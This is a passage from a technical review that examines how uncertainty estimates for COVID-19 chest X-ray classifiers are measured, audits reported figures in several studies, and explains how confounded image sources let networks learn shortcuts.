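$$\text{uncertainty accuracy} - \text{accuracy} = \frac{TU - FU}{N}$$

Flagging raises the score only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. For the ensemble, flagging changes the score by $(5 - 28)/131$, or $-17.6$ percentage points.

A good two-class network can hardly reach that level. Because it chooses the more likely diagnosis, a perfectly calibrated network has at least a 50% chance of being right on any image, even its most uncertain one. Any group of images it flags by entropy therefore contains, on average, at least as many correct predictions as wrong ones, so uncertainty accuracy is best at the threshold that flags nothing. This agrees with the study's curves, in which uncertainty accuracy was highest at thresholds close to 1.

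Mukhoti and Gal had pointed out in 2018 that their version of the score equals the share of accurate patches when every patch counts as certain. Their results also show how the score can reward the less useful method. For a network with MC dropout, they compared two uncertainty scores:

| | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate patches that were uncertain | 89.6% | 67.2% |
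| Certain patches that were accurate | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Combined score | 78.6% | 82.7% |

Predictive entropy flagged more of the mistakes as uncertain, leaving fewer confident mistakes, but mutual information had the higher combined score because it flagged fewer correctly classified patches.

Uncertainty accuracy gives a confident mistake the same weight as an unnecessary check, but a hospital would not. Compared with no flags, the ensemble's flags avoid five confident mistakes and add 28 unnecessary checks. If the radiologist corrects every flagged mistake, the flags are worthwhile when one confident mistake is worse than about six unnecessary checks ($28/5 = 5.6$). The threshold is about seven for MC dropout and four for the combined method. Most doctors would probably accept six extra checks to avoid sending one infected patient home.

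Part of the score is also due to chance. Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, observe that even random uncertainty values will put some accurate patches in the certain group, and that this chance agreement depends on the model's accuracy. The same calculation for the COVID-19 networks compares each of them with random flagging of the same number of images:

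| | MC dropout | Combined method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 95.4% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| Actual flags | 71.0% | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| Same number of random flags | 66.3% | 69.4% | 72.5% |

The actual flags beat random ones by about 5 points for MC dropout and the ensemble and by about 7 for the combined method, which changes their ranking. Ma and colleagues propose a corrected score, the Surplus, that subtracts chance agreement and adjusts for how much accuracy varies. By their formula, the combined method scores 0.27, the ensemble 0.25 and MC dropout 0.22, though these differences mean little with so few mistakes.

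The correction mattered more in their own tests on street scenes. For one network, patches on the border between two kinds of object had the highest uncorrected score of any category, 0.847, but their Surplus was $-0.004$, so the uncertainty was no better than random there.

Uncertainty accuracy is still used. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to improve MC dropout by searching for better dropout rates and layer sizes. Their data included 7,135 images from heart MRI scans. Across the 50 combinations of data and method in their results, uncertainty accuracy was lower than ordinary accuracy in 43, equal in four and higher in three. In most cases, a model that flagged no predictions as uncertain would therefore have had a higher uncertainty accuracy.

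The 2025 study also changed the search objective to give wrong predictions high entropy and correct ones low entropy. But the printed formula adds the entropy of every prediction, right or wrong, to the loss. Minimising this loss pushes entropy down for all predictions, so fewer are flagged as uncertain. That alone could explain much of the reported rise in uncertainty accuracy.

### Error-detection AUROC

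The error-detection AUROC needs no threshold. To compute it:

1. Pair every wrong prediction with every correct one.
2. Count the pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty, with ties counting as half.
3. Divide by the total number of pairs.

In the ten-image example of a referral curve, the wrong answers were first, third and eighth when ranked from most to least uncertain. They rank above 7, 6 and 2 of the seven correct answers, so 15 of the 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.71. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, whatever the error rate.

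Asgharnezhad and colleagues do not report this measure, but their counts limit its possible values. Pairing each of the ensemble's 6 mistakes with each of its 125 correct predictions gives 750 pairs. The five flagged mistakes rank above all 97 unflagged correct predictions, so those 485 pairs are in the right order. The one unflagged mistake ranks below all 28 flagged correct predictions, so those 28 pairs are in the wrong order. The order of the other 237 pairs is unknown because both predictions fall on the same side of the threshold.

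The AUROC must therefore lie between 0.65 and 0.96, and it would be 0.80 if half of the pairs whose order is unknown were ordered correctly. With only six mistakes, even the exact value would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the estimate is imprecise even without a threshold.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that the AUROC also cannot directly compare different models, since each model makes its own mistakes. Suppose a network has an AUROC of 0.80 and makes 6 mistakes that are hard to spot. A worse network makes the same 6 mistakes and 20 more that have very high uncertainty. Its AUROC would be about 0.95, although a hospital would rather have the first network.

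The AUROC also does not show how many of the flagged images would be mistakes, which determines a radiologist's workload, but average precision does. With the images listed from most to least uncertain, it is the share of mistakes so far, averaged over the positions where a mistake appears. In the ten-image example, it is $(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/8)/3 = 0.68$, while random scores would give roughly the error rate, 0.30. Because average precision depends on the error rate, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that a higher value may come from better detection of mistakes or simply from more mistakes.

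*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), on a type of brain tumour, reports the error-detection AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve. It also reports average precision, because mistakes are rare in medical data, and lift, which is above 1 when uncertainty ranks mistakes first. Dividing the precision of the COVID-19 ensemble's flags by its error rate gives a similar figure for a single threshold. The ensemble was wrong on 15.2% of flagged images and 4.6% of all images, a ratio of 3.3.

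The COVID-19 study also does not show whether the softmax probability of a single network would have caught the same mistakes, because all three of its methods average many predictions. Bernhardt and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical image collections and found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat plain softmax. They also found that better calibration does not necessarily make mistakes easier to detect.

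### Three diagnoses and a "percentage uncertainty"

In *Uncertainty quantification in multi-class image classification using chest X-ray images*, Whata, Dibeco and colleagues (2024) set out to extend the matrix from two diagnoses to three. They used a public collection of 619 X-rays of COVID-19, 526 of pneumonia and 732 of normal lungs, and duplicated randomly chosen images from the smaller classes until each had 732. If they did this before setting the test images aside, copies of the same X-ray could be in both the training and test sets.

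The study split the diagnosis into three yes-or-no questions, such as "COVID-19 or not?", and trained separate networks for each. The matrix would also work without this split, because a prediction among three diagnoses is still either right or wrong. Only the threshold would need adjusting, since the maximum entropy rises from 1 bit with two classes to 1.58 bits with three.

A more serious problem arises before the classification. Like Asgharnezhad and colleagues, Whata and colleagues converted the images into features with a pretrained DenseNet, but they used one DenseNet for the normal and pneumonia images and another, with different weights, for the COVID-19 images. The features therefore depended on the diagnosis, so a classifier could learn to recognise which DenseNet had produced them without using any sign of disease. A hospital also could not use such a system on a new patient, because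 it would have to know whether the patient had COVID-19 to choose the right DenseNet.

Without any uncertainty method, the networks were right 92.8% of the time for normal lungs, 93.4% for COVID-19 and 91.7% for pneumonia. The study compared four uncertainty methods: MC dropout, an ensemble of five networks, a combination of the two, and a Bayesian network that learns a distribution over its weights. It reports their uncertainty sensitivity, specificity, precision and accuracy at a threshold of 0.3, following Asgharnezhad and colleagues.

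However, these numbers do not appear to come from an uncertainty confusion matrix. For any such table, sensitivity $s$, specificity $t$ and precision $P$ together determine the share of positive cases:

$$\pi = \frac{(1-t)\,P}{(1-t)\,P + s\,(1-P)}$$

In an uncertainty confusion matrix, the positive cases are the wrong predictions, so $\pi$ should be the error rate and differ from method to method. For the question "normal or not?", the results are:

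| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Implied share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.4% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 36% |
| Bayesian network | 82.2% | 83.0% | 73.0% | 36% |
| MC dropout | 81.5% | 80.7% | 70.3% | 36% |
| Combined method | 72.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 36% |
| Ensemble | 93.3% | 92.1% | 86.9% | 36% |

The first row is an ordinary confusion matrix, so its 36% is the share of normal X-rays in the test set. If the other four methods' "uncertainty" measures really described uncertainty, each method would need an error rate of exactly 36%. The obvious explanation is that they are ordinary measures of diagnosis. They are also discussed this way in the study, for instance where a low "uncertainty sensitivity" is taken to mean that the model misses positive cases. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether high uncertainty identifies mistakes.

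Whata and colleagues also report a "percentage uncertainty" for each method, which is the absolute difference between its score and the ordinary network's. For accuracy on normal lungs, MC dropout's figure is 11.8%, because it scored 81.0% and the ordinary network scored 92.8%. Improvements also count as uncertainty. The ensemble's sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 93.3%, which the study lists as 2.9% uncertainty. On this basis, the study concludes that the ensemble and the combined method give the most reliable uncertainty estimates.

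Some COVID-19 results cannot be right under either reading. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it cannot be lower than both. Yet the ensemble's accuracy of 70.7% is below its sensitivity of 71.4% and specificity of 97.5%, and the Bayesian network's accuracy of 72.9% is below its sensitivity of 77.1% and specificity of 92.2%.

The calibration results are also inconsistent. Whata and colleagues report an ECE of about 0.013 for each of the three ordinary networks, which would be very good, along with their Brier scores. For yes-or-no questions, with a predicted probability $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the Brier score is

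$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct prediction made with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one at the same confidence adds 0.81. A network that gives every image a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. The pneumonia network was right 91.7% of the time but had a worse score, 0.345.

A group of predictions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$ has a Brier score of $(c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$. The second term, averaged over groups, is largest when all groups have the same accuracy, and the first term adds at most the ECE. This gives an approximate upper limit for each network:

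| Question | Accuracy | ECE | Reported Brier score | Highest score that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or not? | 92.8% | 0.0134 | 0.123 | 0.08 |
| COVID-19 or not? | 93.4% | 0.0128 | 0.234 | 0.07 |
| Pneumonia or not? | 91.7% | 0.0130 | 0.345 | 0.09 |

Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score and would raise the limits to 0.16, 0.15 and 0.18. The score for normal lungs could then be right, but the other two could not. The three reported values are also runs of consecutive digits (1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 3-4-5), so they may be leftover placeholders.

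## Using uncertainty to combine several networks

Some groups used uncertainty to make the diagnosis itself. They trained several networks and gave more weight to the less uncertain ones, or averaged many random runs of one network. They reported high accuracy alongside uncertainty scores. However, averaging can make diagnoses more accurate even when the uncertainty scores don't help find the wrong ones, so high accuracy is not evidence that the scores are reliable.

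### Votes weighted by uncertainty

*Uncertainty-driven ensembles of multi-scale deep architectures for image classification* (Arco Martín, Ramírez Pérez De Inestrosa and colleagues, 2022) combines Bayesian networks with different architectures and weights each network's result by the uncertainty of its prediction. The group had first built such a system in 2020, with COVID-19 pneumonia as one of four classes. The 2022 version distinguished healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia with 98.19% accuracy, and diagnosed Parkinson's disease with 95.31% accuracy.

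A simple rule of this kind gives network $i$ a weight that shrinks as its uncertainty $u_i$ grows:

$$w_i = \frac{1/u_i}{\sum_j 1/u_j}$$

Suppose three networks examine one X-ray, and $u_i$ is the spread of each network's output over many runs:

| Network | Probability of COVID-19 | Spread | Equal weight | Weight by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
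| 3 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Combined probability | | | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Equal weights give a diagnosis of COVID-19, but the rule narrowly reverses it. The outcome also depends on the formula for the weights. Weights of $1/u_i^2$ give 0.43, while weights proportional to $1 - u_i$ give 0.57, which is again a diagnosis of COVID-19.

Statisticians weight independent measurements by $1/u_i^2$ when they know the errors. Networks trained on the same images are not independent, and the spread between a network's runs is not a known error. A network that has learned a shortcut may give nearly the same answer in every run. Its spread is then tiny, so it determines the combined prediction almost entirely.

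To find out whether the weighting helps, researchers would have to compare it with an equal vote of the same networks. If the weighted vote did better, that would mean the less uncertain network tends to be right when networks disagree about an image. Referral instead requires uncertainty to be higher on images where the final diagnosis is wrong.

Arco Martín and colleagues also split the three-way diagnosis into two yes-or-no steps, which affects how much uncertainty a doctor should be shown. Suppose the first step separates healthy lungs from pneumonia and the second separates bacterial from viral pneumonia. The entropy of the full diagnosis is then

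$$H = H_{\text{first}} + P(\text{pneumonia}) \times H_{\text{second}}$$

If the first step gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and the second cannot tell the two types apart, the total uncertainty is $0.33 + 0.9 \times 0.69 = 0.95$, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. From the first step alone, the diagnosis would seem fairly safe.

### Why averaging helps even with a useless score

Let $p_t$ be the probability of COVID-19 in run $t$, $\bar p$ the average over the runs, and $y$ the truth (1 for infected, 0 for not). The squared error of the average is

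$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t - y)^2 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the single runs, and the second is the variance of their predictions. The squared error of the average prediction is therefore no larger than the runs' average squared error on any image, and the difference is exactly the variance.

Averaging networks reduces the squared error by the same amount for a given variance, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. If two runs give an infected patient 0.9 and 0.7, averaging them lowers the squared error from an average of 0.05 to 0.04. If they give another infected patient 0.3 and 0.1, it lowers the error from 0.65 to 0.64. The spread is the same for both patients, so it cannot distinguish the correct diagnosis from the wrong one.

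The formula compares the average of the random runs with a typical single run. An ordinary network is not one of those runs because all its units are switched on, so MC dropout can also be less accurate than an ordinary network.

### An EfficientNet with dropout

Gour and Jain (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware convolutional neural network for COVID-19 X-ray images classification*, added MC dropout to EfficientNet-B3, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Their largest dataset had 3,040 X-rays from 1,930 patients, with 546 images of COVID-19, 1,139 of normal lungs and 1,355 of pneumonia. A second had 127 COVID-19 images and 500 without findings. They kept all of a patient's images in the same set and tested on each fifth of the data in turn, a more careful procedure than in most of the early studies.

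The researchers added a new layer of 1,024 units on top of the pretrained network, with a dropout rate of 0.425, and ran each test image 200 times. The new layer alone has 77 million weights, and there were about 2,100 training images. Dropout comes after this layer, so the runs differ only in which of its 1,024 outputs reach the final step.

On the largest dataset, accuracy was 97.7% and the G-mean (the geometric mean of the sensitivities for the three classes) was 98.02%. Accuracy on the second dataset was 99.4%. These results do not show what MC dropout contributed, because Gour and Jain compare their network with other pretrained networks and with earlier studies, not with the same network with dropout off. Their network beat their earlier system by 4.9 points on the same 3,040 images, but the earlier one used a different architecture. They also found that the error rate was fairly stable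 however many runs they averaged.

Their confidence interval for the G-mean, 97.99% to 98.07%, is so narrow because they divided the spread between runs by the square root of the number of runs. Like Asgharnezhad and colleagues' p-value, it therefore depends on the number of runs, not the number of patients. The G-means in the five test rounds were 97.07%, 97.35%, 98.15%, 98.34% and 99.18%, all outside this interval. A rough interval based on the variation between rounds would run from about 97% to 99%.

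The average entropy of 0.0215, which Gour and Jain take as a sign that the model is confident in its predictions, is too low for the number of mistakes. If the most likely diagnosis has probability $c$, the entropy is at least $2 \ln 2 \times (1 - c)$. In a calibrated network, the average of $1 - c$ equals the error rate, so the average entropy is at least 1.39 times the error rate. The confusion matrices contain 67 mistakes among about 3,040 images, or 2.2%, so a calibrated network would have an average entropy of at least 0.031. If 0.0215 is the average over the test images, the network was overconfident.

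Gour and Jain did not test their uncertainty scores against the network's errors, but show nine example images with low, average and high confidence. Their network made 67 mistakes, so an error-detection AUROC would have been far more informative than the one for Asgharnezhad and colleagues' ensemble, which was based on six. Of the 67 mistakes, 54 were confusions between normal lungs and other pneumonia, and the network missed only four COVID-19 images. Infected patients often have clear lungs, so it is odd that COVID-19 was the easiest diagnosis. Differences between the merged image sources may explain it.

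The closest they came to a test was training on one dataset and testing on another. When they trained on a Kaggle collection of 2,905 images, the G-mean was 97.8% on that collection and 94.9% on the 3,040 images, but the average entropy fell from 0.030 to 0.021, so the network was less uncertain even though it made more mistakes. When they trained on the 3,040 images and tested on the Kaggle collection, the G-mean fell from 98.2% to 96.2% and the entropy rose from 0.005 to 0.010, as it should when a network makes more mistakes.

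### UncertaintyFuseNet

Abdar, Salari and colleagues (2021), in *UncertaintyFuseNet*, compared the same networks with and without an uncertainty method. They used 6,432 chest X-rays in three classes (COVID-19, pneumonia and normal) and 19,685 CT images. Their network has a new branch with five convolutional blocks and a second branch that uses VGG16, a pretrained network. It joins the features from the new branch's last three blocks to those from VGG16, so the classifier receives both coarse and detailed information.

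They call their uncertainty method ensemble MC dropout. They describe averaging over several trained networks, but their pseudocode averages repeated runs of only one, so it is unclear how much of an ensemble it was. They write that ensembling allowed them "to improve the model's performance drastically". The X-ray accuracies all fit a test set of 1,288 images, which makes it possible to count the mistakes:

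| Network | Mistakes without uncertainty method | Mistakes with ensemble MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 88 (93.2% accuracy) | 61 (95.3%) |
| Network with three branches | 65 (95.0%) | 62 (95.2%) |
| UncertaintyFuseNet | 37 (97.1%) | 47 (96.4%) |

The weakest network gained the most, and the proposed one got worse. On CT images its accuracy also slipped, from 99.14% to 99.09%. The advantage over the other networks therefore came from its architecture and not from the uncertainty method. (One competitor, DarkCovidNet, appears to beat it on X-rays with 97.458%, but this is the figure for CT images, apparently copied by mistake.)

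Bayesian versions can lose accuracy on other chest X-rays too. Nolde and Lasowski (2021), in *Comparing a deterministic and a Bayesian classification neural network for chest diseases*, found that an ordinary network outperformed its Bayesian version on ChestX-ray14 but not on handwritten digits.

Abdar and colleagues did not measure whether uncertainty was higher on wrong diagnoses. They had a good opportunity to do so when they added random noise to the X-rays. At the strongest noise level, the accuracy of UncertaintyFuseNet fell to 68.3%, but they report only accuracy and similar measures, so it is unknown whether uncertainty rose with the number of mistakes.

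They tested unfamiliar input with a single image, a handwritten digit, and concluded that their network showed its uncertainty much better than the other two. It gave the digit an average probability of 0.41 for COVID-19 and 0.59 for normal lungs, with a spread of 0.49 for each. A probability that averages 0.41 can have a spread of at most $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.59} = 0.49$, and only if every run gives either 0 or 1. So about four in ten runs classified the digit as COVID-19 with near certainty, and the rest classified it as normal lungs with near certainty.

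UncertaintyFuseNet was the most uncertain of the three networks by spread, but the least uncertain by predictive entropy. Its entropy was 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the three-branch network and 0.96 for the simple one. One image is not enough to show which score would be better at detecting unfamiliar input.

### Many Bayesian methods on the same X-rays

*A Comparative Study of Bayesian Neural Networks and Machine Learning* (Yu and Wang, 2025) gives a clearer view because it tested many methods on the same images with the same basic network. Yu (2025) presented the results in a conference talk, *When Deep?*. The study used the COVID-19 Radiography Database from Kaggle, which has 10,192 normal X-rays, 3,616 of COVID-19, 6,012 of lung opacity and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. The basic network was AlexNet, a design from 2012.

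Besides MC dropout and deep ensembles, the methods included:

- **MultiSWAG**, which trains several networks separately, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that each one passes through late in training, and averages predictions drawn from all of these distributions.
- **A Laplace approximation**, which trains one network and then estimates from the curvature of the training loss how far its weights could vary.
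- **Bayes by backpropagation**, a form of mean-field variational inference.

The fifth column below is calculated from the three before it, and the last is Yu's own expected calibration error (ECE). All values are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.8 | 92.4 | 89.8 | +5.3 | 6.6 |
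| Deep ensemble | 88.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 | +3.8 | 0.8 |
| MC dropout | 90.5 | 96.1 | 87.7 | +4.8 | 0.8 |
| MultiSWAG | 93.2 | 92.8 | 76.8 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Laplace approximation | 87.7 | 48.5 | 35.4 | −40.8 | 23.0 |
| Bayes by backpropagation | 76.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | +23.0 | 6.3 |

The deep ensemble was more accurate than the ordinary network, but it was slightly more confident when wrong. The difference between its confidence on right and wrong answers was 1.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary network. MultiSWAG had the highest accuracy and a difference of 16 points. The Laplace approximation hardly changed accuracy and had a difference of 13 points, but its confidence was far too low.

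Yu concluded that ensembling improves accuracy a lot "but not calibration", whereas Yu and Wang credit averaging over several good models with improving both. Both conclusions could seem true because two measures of calibration give different results. By the reported ECE, the deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated. But it was about 92% confident and 88% accurate, a gap only modestly smaller than the ordinary network's. The ECE as usually defined cannot be smaller than this gap, yet the reported ECE is smaller for every method except the ordinary network. Yu may have averaged the error over the four classes separately, which can produce much lower values.

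The choice of architecture affected accuracy more than most of the Bayesian methods did. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50, a deeper network, raised accuracy by 4 to 5% across the Bayesian methods, while the deep ensemble had gained 1.4 points over the ordinary network. Gour and Jain's lead over systems with other architectures could also be due to architecture.

The last row of the table also shows the risk of letting confident networks dominate a vote. Bayes by backpropagation misclassified nearly a quarter of the images and was 99.8% confident in those predictions too. In a vote weighted by the entropy of each method's prediction, it would outweigh all the methods in the table that are more accurate.

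## Image collections in which the source gives away the diagnosis

In many COVID-19 studies, the images of infected patients came from one set of sources and the remaining images from another, so a network could get nearly every diagnosis right by recognising where an image came from, without using any information about the lungs. This method fails at a new hospital, where the source doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The uncertainty scores may still be low, because they measure disagreement between networks that may all have learned to recognise the source.

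### Where the public images came from

Much of the early work used the GitHub collection from which Ghoshal and Tucker took their 68 images. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) described the first version in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* in March 2020, when it held 123 frontal X-rays from websites and publications. In a longer paper of the same name, Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) reported that by September it had 679 frontal X-rays of 412 people from 26 countries, and that 468 of the images came from COVID-19 patients. They extracted some images from the PDF files of journal articles and took others from websites such as Radiopaedia, where doctors post cases. They had no control over any changes the journals and websites had made to the images.

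Doctors are more likely to publish a striking case than an ordinary one. Among the frontal images with a record of whether the patient went into intensive care, about 70% came from patients who did. Nearly a quarter of the frontal images show a patient lying down, which is how staff X-ray people too ill to stand. Cohen and colleagues called the collection "very biased and unbalanced" and a difficult benchmark. In their own tests, they held out all the images from one continent.

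Researchers needed images of uninfected people from elsewhere, and often used a Kaggle collection of chest X-rays from children aged one to five, with normal lungs or pneumonia. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, found that 16 of the 61 studies they examined had used it for comparison, commonly without mentioning that the patients were children. A network can separate these children from adults with COVID-19 by recognising a child's chest. Ghoshal and Tucker's normal and pneumonia images, which also came from Kaggle, were probably from this collection, as were the normal images of Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues.

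Other groups merged several collections. COVIDx, released with the network in *COVID-Net* (2020), began with 358 COVID-19 images from 266 patients. The version in *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021) covered patients from at least 51 countries. That variety does not help much if it is only among the infected patients. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022) examined a version in which every uninfected image came from a single pneumonia-detection contest and the infected ones came from five other collections.

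Merging also produces duplicates. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) took 134 of its COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection, so a dataset that merges the two contains the same patients twice. Roberts and colleagues call such merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". One group whose paper they reviewed claimed to have tested its network on outside data without realising that the data included its own training images.

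Roberts and colleagues searched for COVID-19 imaging models that appeared between January and early October 2020 and found 2,212 papers. In the journal version of their review, they assessed the 62 that documented their methods well enough and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. The preprint covers 61 of these studies. Of those, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Only four of the 24 studies that used traditional machine learning reported any calibration statistics.

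The old collections remain in use. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, still has a section on poorly documented "remix" datasets and classes drawn from different sources. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) used 668 radiographs from the GitHub collection, but its images of COVID-19 and of other pneumonias all came from there.

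### Half the performance lost elsewhere

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, measured how training on such data affects a network. They list Ghoshal and Tucker's study among those in which infected and uninfected images came from separate sources. They call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Statistical methods cannot correct for the source, since removing its influence would remove the diagnosis too. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek says a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets".

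They built two datasets. Dataset I copied the usual recipe, and Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the same region of Spain:

| | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub collection: 408 images, 262 patients | ChestX-ray14, one US hospital: 112,120 images, 30,805 patients |
| Dataset II | Several hospitals in the Valencia region: 1,596 images, 1,015 patients | One hospital in Valencia, earlier years: 96,270 images, 63,939 patients |

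A DenseNet-121 trained on Dataset I did very well on unseen images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. (This presumably means half of its advantage over guessing.) Training on Dataset II and testing on Dataset I also led to a large drop, so a shared region was not enough to prevent the problem.

The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. They did this to test a less worrying explanation for the gap. Images in publications tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish patients counted as infected because of a laboratory test, and some of them must have had clear lungs. The gap also remained when they replaced the DenseNet with much simpler models.

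To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, arrows from published figures, the image corners or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a pair of generative networks to make uninfected images look infected, and the reverse. These networks changed how opaque the lungs were, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the image borders. The diagnostic networks usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

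Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image. In another uninfected image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where infected patients' shoulders tended to be. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability of COVID-19, and compared it with the effects of 1,000 random edits of the same size. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their log odds and p-values.

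| Edit | Change in log odds | Odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patient's marker on an uninfected image | +13.85 | about 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Uninfected patient's marker on an infected image | −5.63 | about 280 times lower | none |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | about 710 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

If the network had given the uninfected patient a COVID-19 probability of 0.001, the other marker would have raised it to 0.999. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.008, so a hospital that refers images with high entropy would accept either diagnosis without a check. These figures show how large the effect can be on individual images, but not how large it usually is.

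Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, about as well on outside images as on images from the training source. If infected patients at both hospitals are more often men, or more often too ill to stand, a network can use those facts and still pass the outside test. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients. They also found that architecture made little difference compared with the choice of data.

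### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Software can now remove these markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that removed all text and annotations from 88.5% of radiographs; another 8.9% had none. Removing text can help networks avoid this kind of shortcut. When the researchers removed text from the test images, a network trained on unaltered X-rays to recognise the beam's direction became less accurate, while networks trained without text kept their accuracy.

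This repair is not enough for COVIDx, however. Dhont and colleagues set every pixel outside the lungs to zero before training, which removes markers, corners and shoulders. Their networks still classified COVIDx images almost as accurately as before and still did badly on images from Valencia. The lung area must therefore also have contained a cue, which Dhont and colleagues attribute to differences in overall pixel values.

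Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a test for this kind of cue. Contrast and sharpness depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. The signs of pneumonia are also patterns of contrast, so nobody can simply cut the cue out of the picture. The test uses networks that the researchers call shortcut detectives, each of which can recognise one cue and knows nothing about disease:

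1. Take 46,894 normal X-rays from one Boston hospital and divide them into two halves at random.
2. Alter the sharpness of every image in one half. (A separate detective does the same for contrast.)
3. Train a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image shows disease, it can only learn the alteration.
4. Check that the network cannot separate infected from uninfected patients in a collection without the shortcut, where its AUC should be about 0.5.
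5. Add the shortcut to one group in that collection and check that the AUC is now close to 1, or close to 0 if the cue is in the uninfected group.
6. Apply the network to a COVID-19 collection. An AUC far from 0.5 means that the cue goes together with the diagnosis.

The images for steps 4 and 5 came from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Detroit. The infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals between March and October 2020, and their labels came from RT-PCR tests within seven days of the X-ray. All five architectures that Zhang and colleagues tried passed, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 in step 4 and 1.00 or 0.00 in step 5.

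On COVIDx, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On three collections that medical institutions had put together, the values were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained one diagnostic network on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and tested both on those three collections:

| AUC | Own test images | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
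|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Trained on Henry Ford images | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A detector that had never been trained on COVID-19 images separated the two groups in COVIDx by sharpness (0.84) better than the Henry Ford network separated them by diagnosis (0.78). Training favors whatever best predicts the label, so training on COVIDx does not push a network to rely on subtler signs in the lungs.

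The test can find only cues that researchers already suspect, and Zhang and colleagues assumed, when validating their detectives, that the Henry Ford images had no contrast or sharpness shortcut. The network that scored 0.78 may also owe part of that score to cues such as beam direction, which DeGrave and colleagues found to carry over between hospitals. Still, its results are stable across four data sources and close to those of human readers, whereas an AUC of 1.00 is implausible for a disease that often leaves the lungs clear.

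### Why averaging may not reveal a shortcut

Epistemic uncertainty scores depend on disagreement between networks that fit the training data. Bayesian averaging weights each network by how well it fits those data, which favours the shortcut. Let $S$ be the networks that rely on the source of an image and $L$ those that rely on the lungs. By Bayes' rule, after training data $D$,

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \frac{p(D \mid S)}{p(D \mid L)}$$

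The last fraction compares the probabilities that the two groups assign to the correct labels, multiplied over all the training images. Suppose there are only 100 images, and the networks in $S$ give each correct label a probability of 0.99. Because some infected patients have clear lungs, the networks in $L$ give the correct labels a geometric average of 0.57, which is about what an AUC of 0.78 allows. The fraction is then $(0.99/0.57)^{100}$, or roughly $10^{24}$. Unless the prior favours the networks in $L$ by a similar factor, they have practically no influence on the average.

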